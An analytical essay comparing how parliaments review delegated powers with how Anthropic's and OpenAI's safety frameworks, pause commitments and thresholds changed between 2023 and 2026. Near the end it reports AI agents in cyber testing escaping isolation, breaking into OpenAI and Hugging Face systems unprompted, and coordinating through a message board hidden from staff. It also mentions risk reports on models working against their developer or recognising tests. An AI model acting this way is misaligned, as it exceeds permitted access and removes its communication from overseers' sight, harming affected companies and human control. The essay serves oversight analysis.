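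The European Parliament and the Council first gained a veto over the Commission's secondary legislation in 2006, after complaints about a democratic deficit, according to the London School of Economics article *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016). At first they could object only on certain listed grounds. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 created delegated acts, which they can veto on any grounds. The law that delegates power to the Commission sets the time limit for objecting, usually two months, and either body can normally extend it by two more. If neither objects in time, the act enters into force.

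The required majorities are high. In Parliament, more than half of all members must vote for an objection, so being absent has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs at least 72 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a bare majority of governments is not enough to stop an act.

In July 2022, for example, the European Parliament failed to block a Commission act that would let some gas and nuclear projects count as sustainable investments. Its economic and environment committees had voted to object, but the full Parliament fell short of the 353 votes it needed, according to EU Law Live, which also described an objection by the Council as "rather unlikely".

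Parliament did object in 2014 to an act on labelling nanomaterials in food. The Commission's definition would generally have counted an ingredient as a nanomaterial only if at least half of its particles were small enough. The European Food Safety Authority had recommended a lower threshold, for example 10 per cent, while the safety of these materials remained uncertain. Members argued that the 50 per cent figure had no sound scientific basis and could exempt many substances from the label, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work. Here the reviewers were independent of the Commission and had an expert agency's advice to set against its proposal.

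Such objections are unusual. The LSE article counted both successful and failed attempts to veto the Commission's rules and found a "dearth" of them. Even reviewers who are independent of the rule-maker evidently refuse few rules when an objection needs so large a majority and silence counts as consent.

Another explanation is that the Commission settles many disputes early. It consults experts from national governments while it drafts an act, and Parliament and the Council can revoke the delegated power if they lose confidence in how the Commission uses it. A count of votes leaves out any changes the Commission made to avoid a vote, as it does for ministers in London. The failed 2022 vote is better evidence, because it shows that strong opposition in the responsible committees was not enough to block the act.

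### Control orders and the yearly vote

American rules and European delegated acts generally stand unless someone stops them. Some laws reverse this default. The UK's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 let the government impose control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects whom it could not put on trial or deport. These powers expired after a year unless both Houses of Parliament voted to renew them.

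Parliament renewed the powers in every annual vote from 2006 to 2011. The Commons voted 206 to 85 for renewal in March 2010, according to UK Parliament's *Commons renews control orders under 2005 Terrorism Act* (2010). In the Lords, an attempt to block renewal failed by 135 votes to 48 in 2009, and a similar attempt a year later failed by only 57 to 49, as PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) records. The second attempt would have succeeded if five peers had switched sides.

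Members disagreed about how much the yearly votes achieved. During debate on the law that replaced control orders, one MP who preferred annual reviews to less frequent ones still warned colleagues not to delude themselves "about the extent of the impact", according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill*. Another had complained about how few MPs attended the votes.

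Parliamentary committee members wanted more demanding reviews. According to the UK Government's published response, they asked for the independent reviewer of terrorism law to report at least a month before each debate, which would have given members time to study the evidence. They also wanted the powers to lapse unless Parliament passed a new Act, which MPs and peers could have amended. The government kept the existing order, which Parliament could only accept or reject.

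Control orders ended in 2011 because a new government decided to replace them, not because a renewal vote failed. As in Washington, the policy changed after new people took charge of it. The government had taken office in May 2010, and in March 2011 ministers asked for one last extension, to 31 December, while they prepared the new law (Parallel Parliament, *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005*, 2011).

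The replacement powers lasted five years at a time. When ministers sought to extend them in 2016, PSA Parliaments argued that the expiry clause could have some effect even if the extension passed, because the Lords would debate whether the law was still justified. That is a reasonable case for holding a review, but such a debate may not change the decision.

### Six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act

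The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the UK government emergency powers, most of which would expire after two years. Some MPs wanted an earlier end date. The government did not want to have to pass a new law sooner, so it offered MPs a vote every six months. De Londras explains in *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020* (2021) that these votes were a compromise and not part of the original plan.

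The votes had a different default from the yearly votes on control orders. Under section 98 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020), the powers ended early only if MPs rejected a motion to keep them, and a minister then had 21 days to end them. The minister had to arrange a vote "so far as practicable", but without one the powers would have continued until the two years were up. The House of Lords had no part in the process.

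| Date | For keeping the powers | Against | Time for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2020 | 330 | 24 | 90 minutes |
| 25 March 2021 | 484 | 76 | Three and a half hours, shared with three other items |
| 19 October 2021 | Approved without a count | | 90 minutes |

MPs had to keep or reject all the remaining temporary powers together. The Speaker allowed no amendments at the first two votes. At the first, the Speaker explained that an amended motion might leave the courts to decide what the House had meant. After the third vote, an article in The Political Quarterly criticised the short debates and proposed that MPs should be able to end individual powers.

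The government did give up some powers. At the March 2021 review, ministers identified twelve provisions they were ready to end, though the regulations ending them became law only in July. Before the October vote, they offered to drop seven of the remaining 27 provisions and part of an eighth, according to Fowler's *Coronavirus Act renewal* (2021). Richard Fuller MP, who belonged to a group of MPs critical of pandemic restrictions, said nobody forced a counted vote in October largely because the government had already removed most of the extraordinary powers.

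These concessions are evidence that the votes had an effect. Ministers wanted MPs to approve the remaining powers, and the law required ministers to report every two months on which powers were in use. Fowler suggests that the reports made unused powers easier to identify and harder to defend. But a minister loses little by giving up a power that nobody is using, and the concessions do not show that the government lost anything it still wanted.

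The votes also did not cover the restrictions that affected people most. By October 2021 ministers had laid 513 statutory instruments on the pandemic before Parliament, and only 26 of them relied on the Coronavirus Act. Ministers imposed lockdowns, face coverings and self-isolation mainly under a 1984 public health law, which did not require a vote every six months. If MPs had voted to end the Coronavirus Act powers, ministers could still have ordered another lockdown. The government was also copying some of the Act's provisions into other bills, where they could outlast it.

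### Reviews that departments must complete

Many British regulations on business include a promise to check later whether they work. The department responsible must normally publish a post-implementation review within five years of the regulation taking effect, and another every five years after that. Each review should consider whether the regulation met its aims, what unintended effects it had, and whether to keep, change or repeal it.

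The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that checks the evidence behind regulations, reported in 2021 that departments completed only 40 per cent of reviews on time. In *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025), the RPC reported that the share was still under 40 per cent and wrote that departments were not very good at completing reviews on time "(or indeed at all)".

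The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, found a similar problem with environmental laws. The business department had completed two of twelve required reviews on time and four late, and had failed to publish the other six, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.

In April 2025 the RPC published a league table of late departments and got eight of them to promise to clear their backlogs. This helped reduce the number of overdue reviews from more than 80 to 47 by December. The number was still 47 the following May, according to the RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews had become overdue and departments had made little progress on the old ones.

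| Department | When it promised to finish | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Earliest opportunity | One left, drafted and awaiting publication |
| Transport | June 2025 | Nine overdue |
| Business and Trade | July 2025, then April 2026 | Five overdue, four of them new |
| Energy | Summer to autumn 2025, then April 2026 | Five overdue |
| Science | April 2026 | Four overdue |
| Housing | November 2026 | Six overdue |

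The transport department had completed 26 of the 36 reviews it owed by July 2025. The energy department missed two of its own deadlines and finished only one review between December and May. Publicity seems to have led some departments to catch up, much as Karnofsky expected embarrassment to influence AI developers, but the others still missed their deadlines.

A regulation stays in force even if its review never happens, so a department loses nothing by waiting. Completing the review may not change much either. RPC's *From review to reform* says that reviews too often find a regulation working "not as well as it should", and then "nothing changes".

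### Defaults and independence

What happens when a review is missed seems to affect whether it takes place. British governments held every yearly vote on control orders, since they would otherwise have lost the powers. They completed fewer than half of post-implementation reviews on time, and missing one had no consequences for them. Workload explains part of the difference, because a department may need months to gather evidence on a regulation, while Parliament can hold a renewal debate in an evening. The Coronavirus Act votes took place on schedule although the powers would have continued without them, so a fixed date and public attention can help too.

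An expiry date does much less to produce a refusal. In nine rounds of renewal, six on control orders and three on the Coronavirus Act, Parliament never refused. An expiry clause is supposed to make the government justify its powers, but it can also put pressure on members of Parliament. Those who voted against control orders risked leaving ministers with no powers over the suspects and no replacement law ready. Members of a developer's safety panel could face similar pressure if their only alternative to approval was halting a whole project.

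Congress refused most often when the person who had to sign the refusal had nothing to lose by signing. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a strong default for Critical models, but no reviewer outside the company could refuse. The House of Lords, where the government had no majority, came nearest to combining an expiry date with an independent reviewer. In 2010, the House voted to keep control orders by a margin of eight votes.

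## Anthropic's pause commitment and its undefined safety levels, 2023 to 2026

Control orders lapsed unless Parliament voted to keep them. Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, had a comparable default, under which the company would stop training or releasing its models if they became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change this default, whereas a minister needed Parliament's consent to change the one on control orders. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and the fourth revision, in February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause.

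### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a description of a model's capabilities with the safeguards such a model needs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
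| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, and ordinary good practice on release |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security against theft by criminals and terrorists, and release only after experts have tried and failed to extract dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later |

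Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level its models were reaching. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

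The pause depended on staff testing a model each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. Staff aimed to make the tests trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the real danger. A model that passed one round should therefore reach the next before it became dangerous.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff analysed the risk. If they found that the test had been too cautious, they could write a better one, update the policy and continue. Otherwise, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints",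 possibly within a year or two.

Anthropic found the schedule harder to follow than it had expected. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Those are sensible reasons, and the company deserves credit for publishing its own lapses, but it mostly responded to missing its requirements by relaxing them.

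### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" rather than try to describe safeguards for models several generations away.

The 2023 documents differ on what Anthropic's promise to "define" ASL-4 covered. In the policy's more detailed passages, Anthropic promised to describe ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for their warning signs before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In the accompanying announcement, it also committed to writing the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3.

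| Version | Date | Promise about the next level | What Anthropic had defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Early guesses |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Add ASL-4 thresholds, and test against them before releasing an ASL-3 model | No ASL-4 thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reaches it | Higher thresholds, but almost nothing about their safeguards |
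| 2.2 | May 2025 | Same as 2.1 | Same as 2.1 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | None | ASL-4 safeguards abandoned unwritten |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise but moved the deadline from training to release. The company wrote that it was still working on the thresholds.

Five months later, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named two thresholds beyond ASL-3. One was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic expected the first to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to explain what those were "in a future update". For the second, it specified only that ASL-4 security would have to protect a model's weights from theft by states.

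In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its public page of policy updates, however, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The page links to a redline (a copy with every change marked) for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1.

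Anthropic therefore met part of its 2023 promise. It had described the next dangerous capabilities before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, though perhaps not before it started training the models that needed those safeguards. It never wrote the ASL-4 safeguards, from which outsiders could have learned what the company had to build before going further.

### ASL-3 falls due in May 2025

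Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. By May 2025 the evidence on biological weapons had become ambiguous, so this default led Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its newest models needed them.

The company had published a non-binding plan for these safeguards the previous October, with four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers (separate AI models) that check prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered ways around the protections. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies later built similar ones.

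This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that a promise changed what the company did. It comes from Anthropic itself, and the company might have built some of the classifiers without the policy. But few customers would ask for a filter that sometimes blocks their own harmless questions, so commercial demand probably doesn't explain all of them.

Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard over time. In 2023 it promised that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, and that even states could not do so without significant expense. In 2024 it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and employees whom a state had compromised in a highly sophisticated way. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard, it changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders.

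The footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covers theft by these insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal a model. It still covers theft by employees who have no such access and can't request it, who count as a "basic" risk.

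Anthropic's first reason was that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Its second was that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. The first reason has some merit, but a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Preventing that kind of misuse was a main purpose of the security measures in the 2023 policy.

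The timing also counts against the change. Both reasons would have applied equally well in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the narrower exclusion, yet it widened the exclusion only in the month the standard took effect. This does not show that Anthropic would have failed the older standard, but it is what one would expect if a company loosened a requirement because it was about to be constrained by it.

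### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching another threshold, which version 2.1 had set at the point where a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

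Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold but kept part of the requirement attached to it. Anthropic had already volunteered to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, and version 3.0 required it to report on that risk regularly.

Anthropic also dropped its general commitment to pause, which GovAI describes as a promise to halt development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safeguards into those the company will pursue alone and those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself.

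| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, extended to well-resourced attackers |
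| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences |
| Automating the research of large expert teams | Security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument covering users backed by states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

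The first row counts in Anthropic's favour. The company promised to maintain the protections it had already built, so the rewrite did not lower the safeguards on existing models, and the commitments it weakened were about future ones.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, a study by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and decided to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

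Anthropic expected the higher safety levels to require more than it could do, and it changed its promise before those levels applied. That was more honest than writing an empty standard, but it was also an admission that the old promise might have stopped the company.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 Anthropic took a different view of comparisons with rivals. In a footnote to its first policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

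### When Anthropic would still have to stop

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps a conditional form of the pause. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research, and only in two situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

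The conditions in the appendix do not require Anthropic to delay in the case it considered likely, in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and it conceded that it will often lack the information to tell.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced fixed requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. It described these as goals on which it would grade itself openly, not as "hard commitments". It also promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it could not reach them.

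At least one goal has produced results, even though it carried no penalty. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside researchers in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. The company was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But a company that chooses its own goals can pick those it expects to reach, so meeting one is weaker evidence of constraint than keeping a promise that has become burdensome.

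The second new requirement was a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the company believes the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge significant risks even when other companies' models are about as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on whether models might work against the company. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or may recognise more often than it believes when they are being tested. The section also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is no substitute for an outside reviewer.

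Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models met the first condition, though the company was running pilot reviews. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes an opinion on it. The opinion cannot block a decision, and it may arrive after the company has made one, because the reviewer receives the report at about the same time as the board and has 30 days to comment.

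### Who can refuse

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The trust can object to a change, but the policy does not give it a veto.

All eight revisions since 2023 needed the board's approval and evidently got it. The public changelog shows no refusals, but it lists only the versions Anthropic adopted. As with statutory instruments, the absence of refusals does not show how much the need for board approval constrained anyone.

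The board's role in decisions about particular models has changed across versions of the policy. Under the first policy, the board approved the tests in advance, but Anthropic ended this in 2024 because the tests changed too often. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the officer decided whether to release a model, but had to inform the board and the trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.0, the same two people approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it, and inform the board and the trust promptly afterwards.

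Version 3.0 also gave the trust a new veto. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. That argument is the one most likely to be used to excuse weak safeguards. In version 3.2, of April 2026, Anthropic also let the trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

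### A threshold that moved twice

The threshold for automated research now matters more than any other in the policy, because it determines which models count as highly capable. Crossing it can trigger the required outside review and the remaining commitments to delay. Anthropic changed the threshold's definition twice within five months of publishing version 3.0.

In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, set two alternative tests. The first would be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second would be met if progress were twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and AI were a plausible cause of much of the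 difference.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, made the second route harder by also requiring progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to research.

Suppose AI progress peaked at 10 points a year before AI systems began helping with research, and would now slow to 5 without their help. If their help keeps progress at 10, the April definition could count the threshold as crossed, because 10 is double 5. Under the July definition, progress would have to reach 20, double the earlier peak.

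Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the overall trend may continue unchanged. This is a reasonable explanation of the threshold's purpose, and the July wording is closer than April's to the historical comparison in version 3.0. But a company whose models do much of its research can now remain below the threshold as long as overall progress does not speed up. This change is material, meaning that it alters what a commitment requires or when it applies, and it made the remaining pause less likely to take effect.

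Other revisions are harder to classify as stronger or weaker. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model reached the threshold if it gave significant help towards weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the new wording, the damage need only be comparable to the pandemic, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In version 3.4 Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports. It also promised the full text to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance.

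### Was the promise ever unconditional?

The rewrite angered people who had taken the pause as a firm commitment. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that flexibility was the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected this reaction but disputed the premise. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

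The texts support the first of these claims. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would update the policy periodically, including with "course corrections to existing levels", but told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Few people could have inferred from this that the company might remove the general commitment to pause.

The second claim is accurate for 2024 onwards but doubtful for 2023. The original exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only if AI could help defend against the threat, and only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

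The broader exception first appeared in a footnote to version 2.0. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. People who relied on the policy in its first year therefore had good grounds to believe that competition alone would not release Anthropic from it. Those who relied on it later had weaker grounds, although they could easily have missed such a large exception in a footnote.

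### Claude Mythos and the pause of November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This restraint was costly, but the policy did not require it.

None of the four capabilities in version 3.1, which had taken effect that month, concerns cyberattacks. The appendix's commitments to delay depend on whether a model can automate AI research, so hacking ability alone could not have triggered them. The 2 April revision stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which allowed the company to withhold Mythos but did not require it to.

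Anthropic's first policy might have obliged it to hold back Mythos. Under version 1.0, ASL-3 covered any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts had to test such a model for dangerous help with cyberattacks before release. Version 2.0 moved cyberattacks to a list of capabilities to investigate, with no threshold and no required safeguards. When Mythos showed worrying hacking skills, the decision was therefore entirely at Anthropic's discretion. The case shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons, but it is little evidence that the company did so because of its promises.

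In the autumn Anthropic made and acted on further commitments about the pace of its work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic's October Roadmap promised a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. The promise defers another decision, this time to a date anyone can check, January 15, 2027.

In November Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced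 models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause on general release. This was narrower than its 2023 commitment, which also covered training. The announcement appeared in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which has a section titled "Voluntary Actions Taken by Anthropic". That title suggests that the company saw its restraint as a choice. If so, Anthropic can end the pause without revising the policy or asking its board to approve a change.

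## OpenAI's rule for Critical models and the release of Astra

None of Anthropic's models had reached the safety levels it had left undefined when it dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI's equivalent promise was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of cyberattacks at the Critical level. OpenAI had never written a safety standard for that level, and its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development in that situation. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the finding.

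### What the two versions of the framework forbid

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Each model received one grade before safeguards and another after. Staff were to determine the second grade by repeating the tests with the safeguards in place.

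The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and the double grading. It defined a High model as one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model as one that creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI now considered rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards to be a flawed method. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group would judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

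| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | No release until safeguards bring the grade down to Medium | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, with High-standard security during development |
| Critical | No further development until safeguards bring the grade down to High, except work that improves safety | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
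| Rival with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available |

Neither version of the rule is stricter in every respect. The 2023 version specified, at least on paper, what result the safeguards had to achieve. The 2025 version didn't, but it made stopping the default until someone specified the required result. That is a strong default, but OpenAI decides when to set the requirement and what it will be.

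OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. In 2023 a model reached that level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, which perhaps no model will ever do. Under the 2025 definition, doing this in many well-defended critical systems is enough. A model could also reach the level by planning and carrying out novel attacks from only a general goal, and that criterion did not change. The new wording made the rule apply sooner, and OpenAI later described Astra's abilities in terms close to it. By contrast, the definition for biological and chemical weapons became narrower. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could help anyone at all make a known weapon, but the 2025 definition covers only highly dangerous new threats and models that can complete the whole production process without people.

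The decision-makers stayed much the same. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review it. In both versions, OpenAI told the advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and in 2023 it described pausing as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". The group was therefore instructed to prefer a partial pause to a complete one.

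The rival clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the level of safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's October 2024 exception was looser because it applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

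OpenAI judges all of these conditions itself, but it must announce a change, so outsiders should learn if it uses the clause. It did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra in August and early September. The clause would have fit poorly anyway, since it lets OpenAI lower a required level of protection and none existed for Critical models.

### Two promises about the Critical level

OpenAI had deferred both the Critical standard and the revision of the framework that was supposed to come before any Critical model, and the wording of both promises leaves room for argument. The rule required OpenAI to have "specified" the safeguards, but not to publish them. Specifying them was not meant to be enough, since a separate passage says a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. It is unclear whether a halt covers all work on the model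 or only work that makes it more capable, because the exemption for safety work in the 2023 text did not reappear in 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "expect[ed]" to revise the framework, which is weaker than a commitment.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published on the AI Lab Watch blog at the time of the rewrite, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also objected that the framework did not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

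OpenAI had some warning that it would need a Critical standard. It released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026, and its promised yearly review of the framework was due that April. In May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It may have carried out the yearly review internally and decided to change nothing. Either way, the framework had no Critical standard at the start of August.

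### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

The events of that summer began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its other models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff said that the agents had been cooperating for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

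| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face incident, followed by a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI is holding back its largest planned training run and announces that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
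| 3 September | Broad release |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by being rewarded for good results. The company also stopped research models from running code or using tools with possible internet access, then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

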